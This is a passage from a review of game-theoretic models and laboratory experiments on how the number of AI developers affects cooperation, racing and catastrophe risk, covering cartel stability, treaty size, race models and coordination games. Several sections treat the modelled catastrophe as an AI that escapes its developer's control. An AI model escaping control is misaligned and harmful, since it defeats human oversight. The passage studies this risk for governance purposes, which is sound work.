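| 3 | 0.67 | 3 | 14% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 10 | 23% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 45 | 40% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 190 | 64% | 12% |

Most of the advantage of having fewer actors comes from cutting the number to a few. Cutting it from ten to three more than doubles the chance that everyone accepts, while cutting it from three to two adds only eight percentage points.

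### Why two can be a bad number

Two actors do best in every column of the table, but even two can fail to cooperate at all. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. In one of Barrett's examples, two countries that cooperate get 2 each, and two that defect get nothing. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. Two countries that play this game once will both defect.

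Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation, because a country that defects risks losing its partner's cooperation in later rounds. But a developer might expect the winner of an AI race to gain such a large lead that nobody could punish it later. If each round were more likely than not to be the last, the chance of another round would be below the 0.5 that even a two-firm cartel needs to hold together. Some mathematical models of AI races treat the whole race as a single round.

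States sometimes care less about how much they gain than about whether they gain more than their rivals, which political scientists call concern for relative gains. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that this concern impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when more states are involved.

If two states care only about the difference between their gains, no deal can put both ahead, because anything one gains on the other is the other's loss. For example, if a deal gives one state 5 and the other 3, the second will refuse because it would fall 2 behind. Now suppose there is a third state that is outside the deal and gains nothing. The average gain of the second state's two rivals is then 2.5, so signing puts it 0.5 ahead of the average.

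Some scholars dispute that adding states helps cooperation. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoid the argument they are supposed to test. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003), Mosher assumed that states compare percentage gains and that the number of states grows when an existing state breaks up. Under those assumptions, concern for relative gains can still inhibit cooperation as the number of states rises.

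Mosher's dispute with Snidal is about larger groups, so it doesn't make cooperation between two states look any easier. If the American and Chinese governments each care mainly about staying ahead of the other, they could find it harder to reach an agreement on AI than one would expect with only two parties.

### Why important treaties may stay small

No outside authority can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it. Barrett (1994) modelled environmental agreements in two ways. In both models, when many countries shared the resource, an agreement could do little to improve on what they would have done without one.

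Barrett's later model shows why. Each country that cooperates pays a cost c. It adds d to the payoff of every cooperating country, including itself, and b to the payoff of every country that defects. Full cooperation among N countries can last only if

N ≤ (b + c) / d

This limit comes from what the other members would do if one left. If they threatened to stop cooperating forever and everyone believed them, a treaty of any size could last, provided its members were patient. But once a country had left, the rest might still gain by cooperating with each other, so they would not want to carry out the threat. A country that foresaw this could leave and enjoy the benefits for free. The treaty therefore holds only if losing one member would make it pointless for the others to continue.

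In Barrett's example, each country that cooperates gives up 4 and provides a benefit of 3 to every country, including itself (b = d = 3, c = 4). One country cooperating alone therefore loses 1, but two countries cooperating gain 2 each. Those two would cooperate even if a third stayed out, so the third has no reason to join. With five countries, two sign the treaty and get 2 each, while the other three get 6 each. If all five signed, each would get 11.

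At the other extreme, when b = d = 1 and c = 149, a treaty can sustain cooperation among 150 countries. Each country gives up 149 to receive 150, a net gain of only 1. The treaty survives because this gain is so small that one member's departure would wipe it out for the rest. Barrett concluded that countries are least able to sustain full cooperation when they most need it.

In Barrett's model, two patient countries can always sustain full cooperation, but three may not be able to. If two of the three leading AI developers would keep pausing after the third resumed work, the third could resume and still benefit from their restraint. A pause would be more stable if the other two would actually resume too.

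In this model, the limit on treaty size falls when each country's contribution does a lot of good compared with what it costs, because a few countries can then profit without the rest. High stakes alone don't lower the limit, since multiplying b, c and d by 100 makes the gains from cooperation 100 times larger but leaves the limit unchanged. In FAO's calculations, the limit is 67 countries both when the gains are 0.49 and when higher costs and benefits raise them to 49.

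Barrett's pattern may not be general either. Karp and Simon (2012) point out that earlier work relied on particular formulas for costs and benefits. They used a more general method and found conditions under which a large coalition can form even when the potential gains are large.

### How the number grows

These formulas hold the number of actors fixed. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that once some actors can build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, the number who can will probably grow unless someone works to prevent it. The newcomers will differ in their beliefs, values and incentives. Some may be overconfident that their systems are safe, some may care more about profit than about harm to others, and some may work where regulation is weak.

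As the number of actors grows, the least cautious ones matter most. If three developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one will is 14 percent. Adding a fourth developer with a 50 percent chance raises the total to 57 percent, about as much as adding thirteen developers as careful as the first three.

Carlsmith also argues that careless developers may move ahead, because a developer that spends less on safety can spend more on making its systems more capable. More careful developers then have to choose between cutting back on safety and falling behind. If they refuse to cut back, the most powerful systems could end up with the people least fit to run them.

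Carlsmith adds several qualifications. The number of developers matters much less if AI systems prove easy to make safe. The developers with the most money and talent may also be the more responsible ones. Intense competition among drug companies hasn't led to a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and customers have prevented it. Carlsmith treats it as an open empirical question whether the same will be true of AI.

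If Carlsmith is right about the newcomers, an agreement between today's leading developers would last only a limited time unless they kept bringing in new members or found a way to slow the arrival of developers who refuse to join.

### The assumptions that decide the results

The figures for the unilateralist's curse and for unanimity depend on actors deciding independently. Suppose twenty developers all rely on the same safety test, and the test wrongly clears a dangerous model 5 percent of the time. The chance of a mistaken release is then 5 percent, compared with 64 percent if each developer used an independent test with the same error rate. But if the shared test fails, all twenty might release dangerous models at once. Copies of one digital mind might similarly share blind spots.

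How quickly a cartel's members discover cheating can matter more than how many members there are. Ivaldi and colleagues give a formula for two firms that take time to respond to a price cut, which extends easily to more firms. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, two firms could sustain a cartel even if it took seven years to respond to cheating. Three firms could tolerate a delay of about four years, and ten firms about thirteen months. Ten developers who could detect a forbidden training run within a month would therefore be better placed to sustain an agreement than two who needed a decade.

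Differences in size can make shared goods easier to fund but price agreements harder to sustain. Olson's condition is easier to meet when one actor gets most of the benefit, so an industry with one very large firm is more likely to fund shared safety research. A price agreement depends on its smallest member, because a firm with a share s of the profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s to stay in it. At the end of 2025, the smallest of the five leading US developers used about 10 percent of the group's combined computing power. If the five divided profits in the same proportions, that developer would need a discount factor of 0.9, as high as in a cartel of ten equal firms, even though the effective number of developers was only 4.5.

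An agreement's chance of success also depends on whether one defector can undo it. If ten actors each independently have a 90 percent chance of accepting, the chance that all ten accept is 35 percent, but the chance that at least eight do is 93 percent. An agreement that still works with two of the ten missing is thus more likely to succeed than one that needs all three members of a smaller group, which has a 73 percent chance. This applies to a shared reporting standard that can work without every developer, but not to a ban that any one developer could undo.

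## Models of AI races with different numbers of developers

A developer that skimps on safety to get ahead of its rivals can hurt itself and everyone else, whereas a firm that breaks a price agreement mainly hurts its partners. Models of AI races show how much danger each developer would accept with different numbers of rivals. In most of them, more developers means more danger. But the size of the effect varies a lot, and in a few versions it vanishes or reverses, largely because "adding a developer" means something different in each model.

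### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and many later models build on it. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team can raise its score by at most 1 by giving up all its precautions, so when µ is large, capability matters much more than reducing safety.

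Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the benefit of cutting corners is εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The cost is therefore ε/n. In equilibrium the two are equal:

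se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is then

1 − µ/(en)

or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Extra teams don't increase the reward for cutting corners in this model. They make it cheaper, because a team with four rivals will probably lose anyway and so is less likely to be the one that causes the disaster.

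The number of teams and their enmity appear in the formula only as a product, so halving the enmity reduces the danger as much as halving the number of teams. For example, four teams with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1.

### When more teams make the race safer

The result can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is about 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five.

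A team that knows it is very capable has little reason to cut corners. In equilibrium, a team takes risks only if its capability is below a threshold of en − e + 1, which is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five. Each team is therefore more willing to take risks when there are five teams than when there are two. But the most capable team always wins, so a disaster can happen only if every team is below the threshold. The chance of that is 6.3 percent for two teams and 3.1 percent for five. When that happens, the most capable of five teams is usually close to the threshold and therefore fairly careful. Its AI causes a disaster one time in six on average, compared with one in three for the most capable of two.

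This exception holds only when skill matters a great deal. With the same enmity and µ = 1, the risk is 56 percent for two teams and 72 percent for five. The two risks are equal when µ is about 3.8.

The effect of adding teams also depends on secrecy. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, then at e = 0.5 and µ = 6 the risk is about 8 percent for two teams and 19 percent for five. The leader takes risks only when the runner-up is close behind, which is more likely when there are more teams. The AI industry probably resembles this case more than the secret one, since public benchmarks show roughly how far apart developers are, although companies can hide their unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations.

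### Why firms race for a prize they would rather nobody won

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as humans. Each firm divides scarce resources, such as chips, staff and money, between speed and safety. In the model, the industry's total resources are fixed, and when more firms share them, each firm puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

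Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical number of firms above which achieving AGI has a negative expected value for a firm, but the firms race anyway. Below that number, the expected value is positive.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20, whoever built it. If it goes well, the winner gains 10 and the others get nothing. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, and every other firm's is −8. All the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects somebody to build it would rather win the race.

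The cost of the catastrophe doesn't affect that preference. Winning would still be worth 6 more than losing if the catastrophe cost each firm 2,000. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point about races generally. Standard investment theory predicts that firms will delay when a mistake would be very costly, but a cost that falls on every competitor cancels out when a firm compares moving first with moving second.

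The risk of a catastrophe cancels out of a firm's decision about whether to race only if that decision doesn't affect the risk. A firm that makes a catastrophe more likely by racing has some reason to hold back, and this reason is stronger when there are fewer firms, because each is then responsible for a larger share of the risk.

The three economists think their model may explain why some AI executives ask for stricter regulation while spending billions on the race, according to the policy school where two of them work (UChicago Harris, 2026). A rule that binds every firm would free each one from having to keep up with the others.

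The effect of government limits on computing power also depends on the critical market size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer, because firms can use them for safety work as well as speed. A limit on chips could therefore increase the risk in an industry that is already concentrated. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

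### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated how much safer a month's delay would have to make the world for a developer to accept it. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and customers use the rest. Going slower leaves more time for safety research before AI reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all of them.

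Gan measures danger as a running total called cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay would reduce H.

With N developers, each is responsible for 1/N of the danger. If one of them delays by a month, the hazard falls by only V/N. The delay costs that developer r, its monthly discount rate, because its profits arrive later. It also lowers the developer's chance of winning a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever finishes early. Gan puts this second cost at κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying through by N gives

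V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the threshold that the benefit of a month's delay must exceed. Both of its parts grow with the number of developers. Nr grows because each developer takes into account a smaller fraction of the danger it adds. The part with κ grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from, although π shrinks a little with more developers.

If a common rule slowed all developers equally, nobody's odds of winning would change, and the industry would take all of the danger into account. The hurdle would then be r, however many developers there were.

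Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month and κ so that a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. For three developers, Nr is 0.75 percent, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5 percentage points. They would therefore refuse a month's delay unless it cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, which is 33 times the reduction needed under a common rule.

| Developers | Hurdle (percent a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
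|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number, with a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The result is the same with four developers as with five because they have nothing left to divert after spending 5 percent on safety research. Slowing research doesn't lengthen the takeoff period in proportion, because the developers' computing power keeps doubling every six months.

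These inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three developers would spend half of their computing power on capability. The row for three developers is therefore an assumption, and the model determines only how the other rows differ from it.

The results are sensitive to how dangerous a full-speed takeoff would be. If the chance of catastrophe for three racing developers is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes three developers spend half of their computing power on capability, because they would spend more than that even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though not for a full-speed takeoff.

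Reducing the number of developers is one way to slow this race. Going from three developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. If all three remain, the chance falls to 49 percent when a lead is half as useful for winning the prize, and to 12 percent when there is no contest. In this model, a government might reduce the risk as much by making it easier for customers to switch to a later product as by closing a developer down.

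### One developer slows down

A developer that slows down on its own takes a risk, because its rivals may or may not follow. Gan found that when one developer slows slightly, the others slow too if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

where Π is the prize and B is what each developer would be worth without it. With two developers, the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times B, with four more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller than this, the rivals speed up. Restraint by one developer is therefore more likely to spread when there are only a few.

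Even so, restraint by one developer doesn't achieve much. If one of three developers cut its research to the level set by the common rule, the other two would reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop only 27 percent as large as the one the common rule would bring.

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from going faster. If all three developers in the model raised the share of their computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but they would also race harder and use the remaining 75 percent for capability.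 If they used the same share for safety and followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 percent.

Gan models the accord as an agreement that leaves every developer free to choose its pace, and the finding about speed follows almost directly from that choice. The model doesn't include the audits, so it can't show how the accord would slow development if an auditor's warning persuaded a company to delay a dangerous training run.

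### Whether each developer adds its own danger

Gan's main results assume that adding a developer doesn't add danger unless it makes the others race harder. Under this assumption, five developers that each spend half of their computing power on capability are together exactly as dangerous as two that do the same. The assumption isolates the effect of competition, but it seems unrealistic for the risk that an AI escapes its developer's control, because a new developer's system could escape without making anybody else's system safer.

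Gan therefore also tried holding the danger per developer constant, at a third of the original industry's total. The hurdle then barely changes with the number of developers. By Gan's formula, it is 7.5 percent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Each of five developers races exactly as hard as each of two, because a larger group divides the industry's value among more companies, which makes the prize less important.

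The total danger still rises, because five developers produce two and a half times the cumulative hazard of two if each races just as hard. Adding a developer increased the overall risk in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five. Gan presents this as a numerical result, not a general theorem.

A common rule on speed removes most of the problem if extra developers are dangerous because they make everyone hurry, but if each developer is a separate source of danger, some of the problem remains even when they all obey the rule.

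### Why full publication would end the race

In one version of Gan's model, the number of developers makes no difference. Every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, so all of them work from the same frontier. A developer that does more research speeds up its rivals as much as itself. Since it can never get ahead, the prize gives it no reason to hurry.

Publication would also make each developer take full account of the danger. When one of N developers does extra research, it brings everyone's arrival forward and raises the shared danger, each by 1/N as much as if all N had done so. The 1/N cancels out when the developer weighs the two effects against each other, so the hurdle falls to r, the same as under a common rule, and the developers slow down without any agreement.

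Gan describes this as an ideal. A developer that publishes late has a head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some of its research private has a reason to race again. Most open-weight developers do at least one of these. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also get the published findings. It also doesn't cover people who might misuse the findings, because the catastrophe it models is an AI that escapes control. Publication could also let new developers enter, which wouldn't affect the race in the model but would mean more people were able to do harm.

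### Teams that copy whoever is winning

The developers in these models calculate their best move. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assumed instead that teams imitate whichever teams are doing well. Unsafe teams work s times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability p. Han and colleagues asked when safe conduct would spread through the population.

In a short race, where the final prize matters far more than any income along the way, the teams are collectively better off if all of them are safe, provided that

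p > 1 − 1/s

The number of teams doesn't appear in this condition. But safe conduct spreads by imitation only if

p > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s)

where N is the number of teams in each race and H_N is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, safety is better for the group whenever the risk is above 33 percent. With two teams, it spreads only when the risk is above 78 percent, and with five only when it is above 94 percent. Between 33 percent and the higher figure, the teams would all be better off safe but end up unsafe. This range gets wider as the number of teams grows, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

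If the risk is below 33 percent, the model implies that regulators should let the teams hurry. Han and colleagues reach this conclusion by measuring welfare as the average payoff of the teams. In a short race, they find the same thresholds when an unsafe team's disaster also hits its competitors. They don't count harm to the public, and including it would make safety worthwhile at lower levels of risk.

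In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, adding teams can also make safety less worthwhile for the industry, because each team has to pay for its own. Suppose safety costs each team 1 per round, the whole market is worth 6 per round, and nobody checks for unsafe work. Two safe teams spend a third of the market's value on safety, and five spend five sixths. By the paper's formula, universal safety is better for the teams only if the risk is above 33 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

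### Competitors with similar technology

Similarity between two developers' methods can affect their behaviour as much as a change in the number of developers. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) compared one firm with two. Each firm can release its AI before anyone knows whether it is safe, or test it first and perhaps release it later. A firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market. It can withdraw its AI if it proves unsafe, so the model suits serious accidents better than irreversible catastrophes.

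Choi and colleagues found that two firms are more likely to release too early when their technologies are similar. A head start is useful only if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, because a rival with an unsafe product won't be a competitor. If each firm's AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, both are safe 64 percent of the time when the technologies are unrelated, but 80 percent of the time when they share all the same flaws. A head start is therefore useful more often when the technologies are similar.

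Competition can also make firms too slow to release AI. When testing reveals little and the firms' technologies are similar, each firm can learn whether its own AI is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. Each may then wait for the other to go first, even when they would earn more in total by releasing together, just as people are tempted not to volunteer when one person's effort is enough.

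Having only one firm doesn't guarantee good timing either. A monopolist ignores harm that it doesn't have to pay for, but it also ignores benefits to customers that it can't charge for. Choi and colleagues show that its timing is right for society only if the share of the total benefit it earns as profit equals the share of the harm it pays for. For example, a firm that pays for a fifth of the harm it causes would have to earn a fifth of the total benefit, with the rest going to customers.

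### Two firms that can respond to each other

In most of these models, developers choose once and can't react, whereas real companies can watch their rivals and change course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of full speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so the firms run no risk if both advance at g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

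Whether the firms pace depends on how dangerous racing is, how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profits (α), and how quickly its rival's progress lowers them (β). If the hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not, because even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while. Between the two cutoffs, both are stable.

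For example, let α be 2 and β be 1, and suppose safety advances at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms with these incentives might pace forever or race until disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. An agreement could help a great deal, since it would only have to change the firms' expectations.

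Greater danger makes cooperation easier in this model. Moderate danger is the worrying case, because the firms would accept it for profit but the public might not. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their future profits, and note that pacing would be easier for firms that cared about wider losses. Faster safety research also helps. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

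Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose each firm sees its rival's work only after a lag of six months. If keeping pace with safety means working at half speed, a firm that secretly works at full speed gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing may last only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

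This is consistent with *Racing to the Precipice*, even though teams in that model take more risks when they know more about each other. Those teams choose their safety levels only once, so they can use information to judge how close the race is, but not to reward a rival's restraint or respond to its cheating. Companies that can respond in these ways have more to gain from openness.

### From two firms to many

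Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model has only two firms, so it can't show whether pacing gets harder with three or ten. Their other model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives a partial answer. In it, firms advance at full speed until they stop, and can't start again. If everyone sees immediately when a firm stops, and everyone knows that the others are rational, then no firm goes beyond the point where a firm left on its own would choose to stop. Each firm knows that if it stops there, its rival will too.

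Fudenberg and Koh point out that this argument works for any number of firms. With five, the first to stop knows that the other four will see it stop, that the remaining three will see the next one stop, and so on down to the last firm, which has no reason to continue. The number of firms might still change where the stopping point lies, by changing how much each firm gains from a lead.

The chain depends on firms learning quickly that a rival has stopped, and on trust. When the news travels slowly, each firm prefers to stop second, and if it travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither of two firms ever stops. The same can happen if each firm suspects that its rival would never stop under any circumstances, and when trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

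Fudenberg and Koh analyse delay and distrust for only two firms. Trust would probably be harder to maintain in a larger group, because it is more likely to include a firm that never stops.

### What stays fixed when the number changes

The models give different results partly because they reduce the number of developers in different ways. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two removes one developer along with its chips. When Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reduce the number of firms, the remaining firms share the same total resources, which is closer to a merger. Gan's figures for two developers therefore don't predict what would happen if two of today's three leaders merged.

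The right assumption about a new developer depends on where it gets its chips. While chips are scarce, a company that rents them from the big cloud providers mostly uses chips that someone else would have used, as in the model with a fixed pool. A developer in China that trains on Huawei's chips adds to the total, as in Gan's model.

| Model | Number of developers | What stays fixed as the number changes | Effect of more developers |
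|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any | Range of capability, enmity and what teams know | More risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any | The industry's total resources | More spending on speed and more risk |
| Gan, main version | 2 to 5 | Each developer's computing power, and the industry's total danger at a given pace | Each races harder until it reaches the limit, and risk rises |
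| Gan, danger fixed per developer | 1 to 5 | Each developer's computing power and own danger at a given pace | Each may race less hard, but total risk still rises |
| Gan, full publication | Any | One frontier that all developers share | None |
| Han and colleagues, short race | Any | The prize, the speed gained by being unsafe and the risk to an unsafe team | Unsafe conduct wins over a wider range of risks |
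| Choi and colleagues | 1 or 2 | The chance that each technology is unsafe | Release can come too early or too late |
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing | 2 | The number itself | Not modelled |
| Fudenberg and Koh, permanent stopping | 2, with one result for any number | Immediate information and shared knowledge that all firms are rational | There is still a point beyond which no firm goes |

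## Experiments that vary the number of players

In the race models, developers calculate their best move or copy whoever is winning. In an experiment, researchers can add players and watch what people do. Larger groups cooperated less than small ones in markets and in tasks that one person could spoil, but in some experiments larger groups did better at paying for a shared good. As in the race models, the results depend on what else changes as the group grows.

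### Markets with two to five firms

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) compared laboratory markets with two, three, four and five firms. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The firms earn the most as a group if they all limit output, but each could earn more by producing extra while the others do not.

Suppose the price in dollars is 100 minus total output, and production costs nothing. Total profit is highest when the firms produce 50 units between them. If two firms make 25 units each, each earns $1,250, but one could earn $1,406 by cheating, or 12.5 percent more. If four firms share the 50 units equally, each earns $625, but one could earn $977 by cheating, or 56 percent more.

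Huck and colleagues found some collusion in markets with two firms. Three firms tended to produce about the Nash equilibrium amount, while groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced at least that much. If the three leading AI companies behaved like the firms in these markets, they probably wouldn't hold back without an explicit agreement.

Playing for longer doesn't seem to help four firms collude. An earlier experiment found that firms slowly become more collusive if they play for 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth got the same result with two firms, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive.

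*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several other experiments with similar results. Fonseca and colleagues found in 2018 that output became more collusive when the number of firms fell from six to four, and again from four to two. Waichman and colleagues found in 2014 that two firms colluded more often than three, though the difference wasn't significant when managers played. Both results come from markets where firms couldn't communicate, whereas AI companies can talk to each other within the limits of competition law.

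### Pairs against large groups

A group can also fail when nobody gains by cheating. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested this with a task that was only as successful as its least committed member. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the details. Students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each student earned

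60 cents + 20 cents × (lowest effort in the group) − 10 cents × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30, the highest possible amount, if everyone chose 7, and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

In groups of 14 to 16, the first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 percent of the students had dropped to the lowest effort. The researchers then made effort free, and 96 percent reached the highest effort by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, 84 percent dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds.

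Some of the same students then played in pairs, at the original prices. When they kept the same partner, 90 percent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When they changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend. So a small group wasn't enough, and the students also needed to keep the same partner. Leading AI companies face mostly the same rivals from year to year, so they are closer to the fixed pairs in this respect.

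The difference between pairs and large groups makes sense if the students were unsure what the others would choose. A student who is choosing between 7 and 1, and expects everyone else to choose one or the other, earns more on average from 7 only if there is at least an even chance that all the others will choose 7. With one partner, the student needs to be 50 percent confident that the partner will choose 7. With 15 others who decide independently, the student needs to be more than 95 percent confident in each of them.

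Hirshleifer expected people to shirk less when a task needs everybody's effort, but the large groups still failed because even a student who wanted to work hard had to worry that others wouldn't.

The collapse depended on the payment rule as well as the number of players. In a related experiment, groups of nine were paid according to their median effort, so one low choice couldn't bring down everyone's earnings. The level each group settled at depended on its first-round median. Similarly, an AI agreement that still works when one party lags might survive in a larger group, but a weak initial standard could be hard to raise later.

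### When larger groups did better

In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) studied a shared good that depends on total contributions. In this type of experiment, people receive tokens, choose how many to put into a shared account, and keep the rest. Each token in the account pays a fixed fraction of its value to every group member, including those who contributed nothing.

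Isaac and colleagues compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 and found that the two larger sizes provided the shared good more efficiently than the two smaller ones. According to *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, this happened when every member received 30 percent of the value of each token contributed. When every member received 75 percent, group size had no significant effect.

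At a return of 30 percent, someone who contributes a dollar gets 30 cents back and loses 70 cents, whatever the size of the group. But the dollar produces $1.20 in total for a group of four and $30 for a group of 100. People in large groups can therefore do far more good at the same cost to themselves, which may be why they contributed more.

This also helps explain the conflict with the other two experiments. In the markets, each extra firm left less profit for the honest ones and made cheating more tempting. In the effort game, each extra student was another person who could wipe out everyone's reward. In the token game, an extra member changed neither the cost of contributing nor the contributor's return, and a member who gave nothing didn't destroy what the others gave.

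The result also doesn't directly contradict Olson, who argued that large groups struggle partly because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit. Isaac and Walker (1988) found in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* that larger groups did less well when the return to each member fell as the group grew. Even with low returns, large groups may not always fail, since groups of 60 and 100 have provided a shared good when each token contributed returned only 2 to 4 percent of its value to each member.

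Published safety research might be as useful to each of ten developers as to each of three, in which case funding it would resemble the token game with a fixed return. A ban that any one developer could break is closer to the effort game. Adding ten companies to an agreement that covers both research funding and a ban could raise more money for research but make the ban more likely to be broken.

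Large groups contribute about as much as small ones when members can pay to punish those who contribute nothing. Even then, contributions fall if members can't easily see what the others did.

### People racing against one rival

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turned a race model into a game for two people. Each plays a company and chooses safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development moves the company forward one step, and unsafe development moves it 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average length is nine rounds.

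In each round of Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, two companies earn 1 unit each if both are safe and 2 each if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 units, or each wins 50 if they tie. But a winner that was ever unsafe may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the fraction of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the set of pairs.

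Two players who are always safe can expect about 59 units each. Two who are always unsafe can expect about 61 each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. At 60 and 90 percent, both would do much better if both were safe. But a safe player whose rival is always unsafe can expect only 5.4 units. So even at 90 percent, a player who is sure the rival will always be unsafe does slightly better by always being unsafe too.

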